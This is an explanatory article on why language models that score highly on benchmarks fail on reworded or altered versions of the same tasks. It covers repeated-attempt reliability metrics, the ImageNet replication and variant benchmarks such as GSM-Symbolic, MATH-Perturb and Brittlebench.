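# Why AI models pass hard benchmarks and fail on small variations of the same tasks

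## What the gap is and why it puzzles researchers

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an answer key or an automatic check, usually scored by the percentage of tasks solved. The strongest models now score very high on benchmarks that most people would find difficult, but they sometimes fail when a user rewords a task, changes its numbers, asks it again or follows it with another request. Researchers disagree about the cause, and the answer matters to anyone judging whether a high score means a model will perform reliably in use.

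Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described an example in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model agrees that the bug is there, but its fix introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model agrees again, and its new fix brings back the first. This can continue indefinitely. Sutskever found it hard to see how a model that does so well on difficult tests could also do this. His example is an anecdote, but Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) have since measured cycles in which models add and remove the same changes, in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*.

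### How developers train and score a model

Sutskever's explanations depend on how companies train these models, which they do in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result, called a base model, is trained to continue text rather than answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

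Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a pretrained model to answer questions. Developers keep the prediction objective from pretraining but train the model only on well-made examples of questions with answers, which it learns to imitate. Many then adjust its style based on which answers people prefer.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies problems whose results a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers. A set of tasks together with its scoring rule is called an RL environment. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, although Lambert traces similar methods back to 2022. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. SFT typically goes over its data once or twice, while RLVR can go over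 a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times. The algorithm learns from differences between attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem that the model always or never solves. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model gets right 20% to 80% of the time.

This last stage used to take relatively little computation. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised RLVR in early 2025, used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pre-training its base model. By the end of that year, according to Sutskever, who was relying on what people say on Twitter, companies were using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

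The usual headline score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) estimates it by running a model n times on a task and dividing the number of correct answers, c, by n. Five correct answers out of six give 0.83, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A model can therefore score 90% by always solving nine tasks in ten and failing the rest, or by solving every task nine times in ten.

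### Sutskever's two explanations

In an explanation he called the more whimsical, Sutskever suggested that reinforcement learning may make a model so single-minded that it becomes unaware of basic things. He gave no mechanism. Lambert's textbook offers evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since gains from RLVR do carry over to new questions and to some domains outside the training problems.

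His other explanation is about how companies choose what to train models on. They didn't have to choose during pre-training because they used everything, but reinforcement learning requires someone to build each environment, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams doing this. The companies also want a new model to look good on release, so people take inspiration from the benchmarks when deciding which environments to build. He thought they do this inadvertently. It can raise scores even if nobody leaks answers or cheats.

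This would do little harm if practice on benchmark-like problems produced general skill. Sutskever therefore added the condition that models must also be inadequate at generalizing, or applying what they have learned to cases they did not train on. Patel saw two ways to respond. Companies could work around weak generalization by widening the range of environments, so that a model trains on building good applications as well as on winning coding competitions. Or they could look for a training method that lets learning in one environment improve performance in others.

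Sutskever explained the idea by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because companies gather every competition problem they can and then generate more from those.

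A student who does well after 100 hours is presumably more gifted to begin with, so talent could explain the better career, and the comparison doesn't show that long practice does harm. When Patel asked what that student has, Sutskever could only call it the "it" factor. The models' failures are ambiguous in the same way. Heavy training on one kind of problem may narrow a model, or a model that learns poorly may need heavy training to reach a high score. Changing the training problems might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

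Sutskever leaned towards the explanation that models are poor learners. He thought the most fundamental problem was that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this obvious and cited no measurement, but he did offer an argument. Evolution may have equipped people for seeing and moving, which would help to explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. It probably did not equip them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Yet people learn these reliably, from a tiny fraction of the data a model needs, so Sutskever inferred that people have a better way of learning in general.

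He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, though he was sure it would make a difference. When asked for a remedy, he said he had opinions but that circumstances made them hard to discuss. He has a stake in the question, because Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach with less computation than its largest rivals use.

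The puzzle persists in models newer than the ones he was describing. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 of these on questions that are easy for people, chosen because some earlier model had failed them. The five best reached a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed on all sixteen attempts at a question, four at each of its four versions.

### Two meanings of "generalization gap"

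In machine learning, "generalization gap" has long meant the difference between a model's accuracy on the examples it trained on and its accuracy on other examples from the same source:

classical gap = Acc(training set) − Acc(test set)

*Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) gives this formula and treats it as an estimate. The underlying quantity compares training accuracy with accuracy on everything the source could produce, which nobody can observe directly. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, show how much the gap can vary. Their three image-recognition networks all reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training pictures. On new pictures the networks scored 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%, which makes gaps of roughly 45, 29 and 15 points. (The weakest network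 had learned from data in which a fifth of the labels were corrupt.)

The classical measure fits language models badly. A huge mass of pre-training text has no natural accuracy score to put in the formula. Nor does a good result on fresh questions from one source settle what happens when a user asks the same thing another way. The gap at issue for language models is

generalization gap = Acc(P) − Acc(Q)

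where P is a benchmark and Q is a set of variants: versions of the same tasks with the wording, numbers, layout or conditions changed and the necessary skill kept the same. Acc is the average pass@1 over the tasks in the set.

Suppose P consists of 200 arithmetic word problems and a model solves 184 of them, or 92%. A tester writes three variants of each problem, changing names, numbers and sentence order, so Q has 600 problems. The model solves 468 of those, or 78%. The gap is 92 − 78 = 14 percentage points. Suppose the model also solves 95% of the similar problems it trained on, which came from the same source as P. Its classical gap is then 95 − 92 = 3 points, and a developer who looked only at that gap would see nothing wrong.

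It is tempting to conclude that this model had merely learned the test. Image recognition offers a warning against concluding that too quickly.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labeled with what it shows. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against the same test pictures for almost a decade. Many expected that the models had overfit to the test, meaning they had improved more on those pictures than at the task itself. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site used for the original, chose pictures uploaded in a similar period, and had crowd workers check the labels using the original instructions.

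Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts. With S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the wider pools of pictures they represent, their formula in terms of accuracy is:

Acc(S) − Acc(S′) = [Acc(S) − Acc(D)] + [Acc(D) − Acc(D′)] + [Acc(D′) − Acc(S′)]

Acc(S) − Acc(D) is the adaptivity gap, the inflation in accuracy from tuning models to the test pictures. Acc(D) − Acc(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the old pool and the new. Acc(D′) − Acc(S′) is random sampling error, which for 10,000 pictures is about one point either way, too small to explain the drop.

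Researchers cannot tell from a single model's score whether it fell because of adaptivity or because the pictures changed, but they can tell from a long series of models. If tuning had inflated the old scores, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new set because they had been through more tuning, but they lost slightly less. Across the ImageNet models, new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored ten points higher than another on the old test scored about eleven points higher on the new one. The ranking barely changed. The top model fell to third, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the modern period, was 64th on both lists. Recht and colleagues noted that this comparison would not detect tuning that had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

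They thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. For each picture they had recorded the selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its label. They assembled three test sets from the same candidates, all with correct labels, and this seemingly minor choice of which pictures to include shifted the change in accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, fell by 3.2 at 0.85, and rose by 2.1 at 0.93.

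Later work explained more of the gap. The 0.73 set should have matched the original, whose average was 0.71, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not. Recht and colleagues had relied on about ten workers per picture, which gives a noisy reading, and the Flickr candidates were generally less clear than ImageNet's pictures. A high reading was therefore more likely to overstate a candidate's clarity. With 40 workers per picture, the averages were 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

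Grading also matters, because many photographs contain more than one object, and a model can name one correctly and still get no credit. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) re-examined 315 networks, which lost roughly 6 to 14 points under the usual rule of accepting only one label per photograph. When any valid label counted as correct, the networks lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one.

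Sutskever's claim about people may still be partly right. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people classified the old and new pictures about equally well. That result is slightly at odds with the lower selection frequencies. If it is right, the new pictures are harder for models but not for people, though the difference is probably far smaller than the first results implied.

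### Candidate explanations

For language models there are six main candidates, and several could be true at once. They lead to different predictions.

- The model may be inconsistent at random. It has the skill, and every attempt carries some chance of a slip. Repeating the original question should then produce failures about as often as rewording it does.
- The variants may be harder, as the new ImageNet pictures were. In that case people should find them harder too, and models that never met the benchmark should also lose accuracy.
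- Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, may have raised the original score. It helps less with a variant, so the gap should shrink on benchmarks that are newer than the training data.
- Developers may have aimed training at the test without any leak, by building RL environments that resemble it. Close variants might then go well, with the losses appearing where a task needs the same skill in an unfamiliar setting.
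- Reinforcement learning may have narrowed the model to a few ways of solving a problem. Given enough attempts, the base model should then find solutions that the trained model no longer produces.
- The model may be too small, or its training too short. The gap should then close as developers scale up the same recipe, which is what Sutskever doubted.

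## Choosing a score that shows unreliability

A score of 90% on ten tasks can come from Model A, which always solves nine and never the tenth, or from Model B, which solves each one nine times out of ten. Model A will fail the tenth task however often it retries, but a user who finds out which task that is can give it to someone else. Nobody can know in advance which of Model B's answers will be wrong, but retrying will nearly always fix them if somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that accuracy scores can't distinguish an agent that fails predictably from one that fails equally often but at random. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools.

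Testers can tell A from B only by running each task several times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run, and for rarely stating how many runs they used.

### Scores from repeated attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k are correct. If p is the model's true chance of solving the task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

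pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Averaged over the ten tasks, these scores separate the two models:

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |

The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 measures how much results vary from run to run. Tasks that the model never or almost never solves account for most of the gap between pass@4 and 100%.

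Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick a working program out of several candidates. Nobody picks out the good attempts in customer service, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service agents.

In practice p is unknown, so testers estimate both scores from n attempts, of which c were correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

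Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on five attempts out of six. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. Every choice contains at least one success, because only one attempt failed, so pass@4 is 1. Five of the 15 choices leave out the failed attempt, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

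Raising 5/6 to the fourth power instead of counting gives 0.48, which overstates pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut treats one successful attempt as though it could count several times, when a user would need a new success each time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the matching shortcut for pass@k gives figures that are too low.

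Even the correct formula gives coarse estimates when n is small. With six attempts, the estimate of pass^4 for one question can only be 1, 0.33, 0.07 or 0. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a question will get all six attempts right about 53% of the time, and the estimate will then be 1 when the true value is 0.66. These errors tend to cancel over hundreds of questions, but a perfect record on one question is weak evidence that the model is reliable on it.

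More attempts at each task also can't replace more tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average score was 48%. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points when they allowed for there being only 20 tasks, and 2.5 points when they wrongly treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks. An average can also hide declines on individual tasks. When Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on business tasks, its average on 104 banking-support tasks rose from 48% to 62%, but its measured success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls will be noise, since only 46 of the changes in either direction were statistically clear.

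### Agents that succeed once but not every time

In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up orders or flights, and has to follow the company's rules. The agent passes if the database is in the right final state and its replies contain the information the customer needed. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%.

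GPT-4o's score would have fallen further, to a pass^8 of 0.61^8, or about 2%, if it had had a 61% chance on every task. It must have solved a fair share of the tasks almost every time and failed mostly on the others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when attempts share a hidden cause that makes success more or less likely, the chance that all k succeed is at least the overall success rate raised to the power k. A large difference between the two figures means that failures cluster.

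Later agents are still inconsistent. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on every task. They measured consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. This gives 1 for a task that the model always or never solves, 0.64 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it solves half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which can happen because a model that fails a task every time scores 1 on it.

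Faulty answer keys do not seem to explain the inconsistency. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, accuracy rose but consistency did not reliably improve.

But an agent can go wrong at many points in a long task, so these results don't show whether models are also inconsistent on simple ones.

### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

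Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues, consists of single questions that a model answers without tools. One shows a neon sign with letters in different colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

The team began with elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media after model releases. From 500 trial questions, they listed 23 abilities, such as counting objects and reordering strings. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that each had to test one ability, need no expertise and be simple enough that a failure would look absurd. Each seed also had to make at least one of five existing models fail at least once in four attempts.

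For each seed, the team wrote four variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. The correct answer could change, but the variants were meant to test the same ability at the same difficulty. The team kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. They could not find four such variants for six of the seeds, which left 315 families of five questions.

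Four people then tried each seed with pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. They answered 80.3% correctly. The team removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people had solved the seed. It removed another 115 after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and unfaithful variants. Finally, it dropped one variant from each remaining family, usually the one that was easiest for models. This left 136 families of four questions each, or 544 questions, 316 of which include an image.

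Because the questions were chosen as known weak spots, a model's error rate on them doesn't directly measure its error rate in everyday use. The team selected only questions that older models had failed, and 16 of the 18 models it later tested came out after it had finished collecting questions. But the team also used answers from models it was testing when it audited the questions and chose which variants to drop, so the selection was not independent of those models' mistakes.

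The human comparison is also weaker than it looks. People answered 90.8% of the retained seeds correctly, usually in about a minute, but the team had kept only seeds that at least three in four people could solve. It did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts at the same question. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people probably make most of their mistakes on particular questions, which would raise that figure, so 21% is not an estimate of human reliability. The best models beat the human score on single attempts, and there is no evidence that people would do better than those models at getting 16 attempts in a row right.

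### What the 18 models scored

Each model made six attempts at every question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. Another model checked the answers graded as wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct.

The strictest score is family pass^4, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts at each. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of those sixteen attempts is correct.

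family pass^4 = the product of the four questions' pass^4 values

family pass@4 = 1 − the product of the four values of (1 − pass@4)

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in five of six attempts and the other three questions correctly in all six. Its family pass^4 is 0.33 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 0.33. If it gets five of six attempts right on all four questions, its pass@1 is 0.83, but its family pass^4 drops to 0.33^4, or about 0.01.

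These are the scores of the top five models and three others, each at the highest reasoning effort that Kelly and colleagues tested:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
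| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Family pass^4 can be well below pass@1 even when a model's error rate is small, because errors compound over sixteen attempts. A model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly would get sixteen in a row right 85% of the time, which is close to the top five's average of 85.8%. At 98% the figure would be 72%, and reaching 90% would take a success rate of 99.3%. The top five average 96.9% on pass@1, which would give a family pass^4 of about 60% if their errors were spread evenly over the questions. Their actual score is much higher because their errors are concentrated on a few questions.

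Compounding also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4. Family pass^4 scores have margins of error of four to eight points either way, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

Whether it is reasonable to require sixteen successes in a row depends on how the model is used. Someone who checks every answer before acting on it can rely on pass@1. A company that leaves a model to process thousands of documents unattended needs long runs without a failure, so the strict score is more informative. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish coding assistants, whose work a person reviews, from chatbots that deal with customers directly.

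Within each company, more capable models generally scored higher, with exceptions. Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon beat its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, by about five points, which is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.6%. Kelly and colleagues attribute this gap largely to refusals, where the provider's safety system blocks an answer. Opus refused on 1.6% of attempts. Even if every refusal, cut-off answer and technical error counted as correct, Opus would score 67.4% and Sonnet 70.0%, so refusals explain only part of the gap.

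### What extra reasoning fixes

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, although it was also one of the models tested. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification and attributed 72% of wrong answers to visual errors. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle.

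People and models find different questions hard, so the questions are not simply difficult in general. On the candidate seeds, people did worst in mathematics and symbol handling, at 76%, and best in vision, at 84%. On the final seeds, the models scored 98% in mathematics and symbol handling and 83% in vision. Because the two sets of seeds differ, only the order of the categories is comparable, and that order is reversed.

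Many models can write out reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. Kelly and colleagues tested each of the 18 models at high and low effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort. In mathematics and symbol handling it rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but in vision only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The 18 models showed the same pattern, gaining an average of 28.5 points at following strict constraints but only 1.9 points at counting objects. Extra reasoning presumably helps less in vision because a model that misperceives a picture reasons from the wrong description.

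A little reasoning often produces most of the gain. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% without reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen did not improve beyond low effort.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the 544 questions at least once in four attempts (pass@4) at both low and high reasoning effort. The share it solved in all four attempts (pass^4) rose from 90.7% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort. The extra reasoning made the model consistent on questions it could already solve some of the time, but didn't help it solve the remaining questions, of which there were about eleven.

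### Whether the model lacks a skill

Family pass@4 was at least 98.5% for all 18 models, and 100% for most. Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability. The score doesn't support this conclusion, because it counts a family as passed if the model solves any one of its four questions. A model that always solves three questions in every family and never solves the fourth would still score 100%.

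Their comparison of questions within a family is better evidence. If a model lacked a skill, it should fail all four questions that need it. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single questions was 93.8%. Its family pass^4 would also have been 93.8% if it had always failed whole families together, and 0.938^4, or 77.4%, if its failures on different questions had been independent. It was actually 80.5%, about a fifth of the way from independent failures to fully shared ones. Across the top 12 models, family pass^4 was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than what independent failures would give. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models failed at all, it failed on just one question and got the other three right on all six attempts.

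So models mostly do not lack whole skills such as counting or tracking positions. Random slips explain part of the remaining failures. Averaged over the models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got right on only some attempts.

The other half came from questions that a model failed six times out of six. Chance is unlikely to explain those, because a model that fails one attempt in ten would fail six in a row about once in a million times. Models from different companies also tend to fail the same question. In families where at least three models failed, the worst question accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a question at random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, and there were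 11 failures in total on the other three questions.

Something specific to such a question must make models with the general skill fail it. One recurring example is partly hidden or overlapping objects, which played a part in 16% of the cases where a model failed a question. People tried only the seeds, so these variants may be harder for people too.

Rewording generally did little harm. For the top 12 models, pass^4 on the seeds and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. But the seeds were as new to the models as the variants, so no model could have done better on the seeds by having seen them in training. That can't be ruled out for a public benchmark that has been online for years.

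## Writing variants of a task and reading the drop

A tester can check whether a model's score on an established benchmark will hold up by changing the questions and counting how many the model still gets right. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on the old wording, or the new questions may be harder or less clear. The right explanation depends on what the tester changed and how carefully.

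### Kinds of change

Suppose a benchmark asks, "Ava buys 4 pens at $3 each and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?" The answer is $8. The table lists changes to this question, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Change | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and formatting | "Ava buys 4 pnes at $3 eech", or extra blank lines | Sensitivity to the surface of the text |
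| New names or numbers | Omar buys 7 pens at $2 each | Recall of the old answer, or weak arithmetic |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Two of the pens are blue." | Trouble telling which facts matter |
| Code rewritten with the same behaviour | A program that adds up the prices uses a "while" loop instead of a "for" loop | Reliance on how code usually looks rather than on what it does |
| Altered condition | "Every third pen is free", which makes the answer $11 | Use of a familiar method where it no longer applies |

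The order is only approximate, since a sentence full of typos can do more damage than a new name.

Altering a condition also differs from the other changes because it changes the skill needed. Someone who can solve the original problem should be able to solve the other versions, but the free pen requires a new step. Strictly speaking, this version is therefore not the kind of variant needed to measure the generalization gap. Wrong answers to it can still be informative. A model that answers $8 has probably missed the new condition, while one that answers $10 may have noticed it and made an arithmetic mistake.

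### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known test of this kind starts from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new test sets of 100 questions, then tested 25 models on them.

For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was on the high side of the model's range across the new sets. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. The size of the drop varied a lot between models, and it was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

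Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. In one problem, the model has to calculate the cost of a 60-minute phone call whose price per minute drops after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second price drop, and the hardest adds a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each added clause. That isn't surprising, because the longer problems need more calculation, and people would presumably make more mistakes on them too.

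The paper emphasized how far scores varied between the 50 sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 apart. But each set had only 100 questions. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on a set would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The spread shows that a model can solve one version of a problem and fail another, but it is no wider than an ordinary error rate would produce. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial on basic statistics for testers, uses the paper as its case study.

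Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. They fitted a statistical model to each one's answers:

log-odds(correct) = aₜ + b × variant + c × number load

Here aₜ is a separate baseline for each template t, so the method compares every question with its own variants. "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version, and b measures the effect of being a variant. A first analysis without the last term found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8 of the 20 models.

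The last term, number load, accounts for a flaw in the test. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that their number ranges did not grow significantly. Długosz and colleagues defined number load as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers in a question. Ava's problem, with 4, 3 and 20, has a load of about 2.4, and a version with 47, 38 and 2,000 would have one of about 6.6. Once they controlled for number load, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

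For one of the remaining models, Microsoft's phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests weak calculation rather than weak reasoning. Długosz and colleagues found only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, for whose drops they could find no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

With only 100 originals, a statistical test can miss a real drop of several points, so the 12 models without a significant change may still do worse on the variants. All 20 models are also old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which limits how far the result applies. Still, the reanalysis undermines the inference from a small average drop to a general inability to reason.

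### The irrelevant clause

The most striking result in GSM-Symbolic came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

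Every model did worse on such questions, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem first didn't reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and turn statements into operations without understanding them.

The blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this test in March 2026 on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the original questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

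Then GPT-5.5 checked whether each of the 945 clauses was irrelevant and accepted only 117. One rejected clause says that officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point shots as two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. One accepted clause mentions unpaid leave in a month the question does not ask about. On questions with accepted clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

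So most of the famous drop may reflect a sensible guess about why someone would mention the small kiwis. But the auditors were language models too, and they may have rejected the clauses that mislead language models, which would leave an easy test. They also disagreed with each other. Claude Opus would have kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, although the drop vanished under either selection. Giving the rejected questions to people would show whether the clauses are ambiguous or only confuse models.

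The drop might also come from adding extra text, whatever its content. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) controls for this by pairing each irrelevant clause with a filler clause of similar length that has the same digits but doesn't suggest a calculation. If a model fails with the irrelevant clause and succeeds with the filler, the failure must come from how it interprets the irrelevant clause. In a related check, adding harmless padding of the same length as a genuine extra step changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so length alone had little effect.

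### Altered competition problems

MATH-Perturb, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), alters each of 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, in two ways. The original solution method still works after the simple alteration but not after the hard one.

For example, a standard inequality shows that the smallest value of x + 9/x for positive x is 6, at x = 3. Replacing 9 with 16 is a simple change, because the same inequality gives the new answer, 8. Requiring x to be at least 4 in the original problem is a hard change, because the inequality still gives a minimum at x = 3, which is no longer allowed. The correct answer is then 6.25, at x = 4.

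Models did much worse on the hard alterations. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Huang and colleagues described cases in which a model used a method it had learned without checking that it still fit the problem. This is a more specific kind of memorization than recalling an answer, and it matches what users complain about. But a hard alteration often makes the problem harder for anyone, so the drop reflects both this memorization and the added difficulty.

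Both of those models are long out of date, and later models' success on grade-school variants doesn't show that they would notice when a method for solving a competition problem no longer works. Some newer tests change the task in a different way. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguises questions with ciphers and reversed text, so a model that could solve the underlying problem can still fail by decoding the question incorrectly.

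### Typos, spacing and paraphrase

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from eight public benchmarks while preserving their meaning. They misspelled, split and merged words, padded questions with quotation marks or blank lines, added material such as personas and emotional phrases, and had GPT-4o write paraphrases. A language model and three human annotators found that 99.8% of the cases they judged kept all the crucial information.

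The table gives the points lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change in its category, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
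| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

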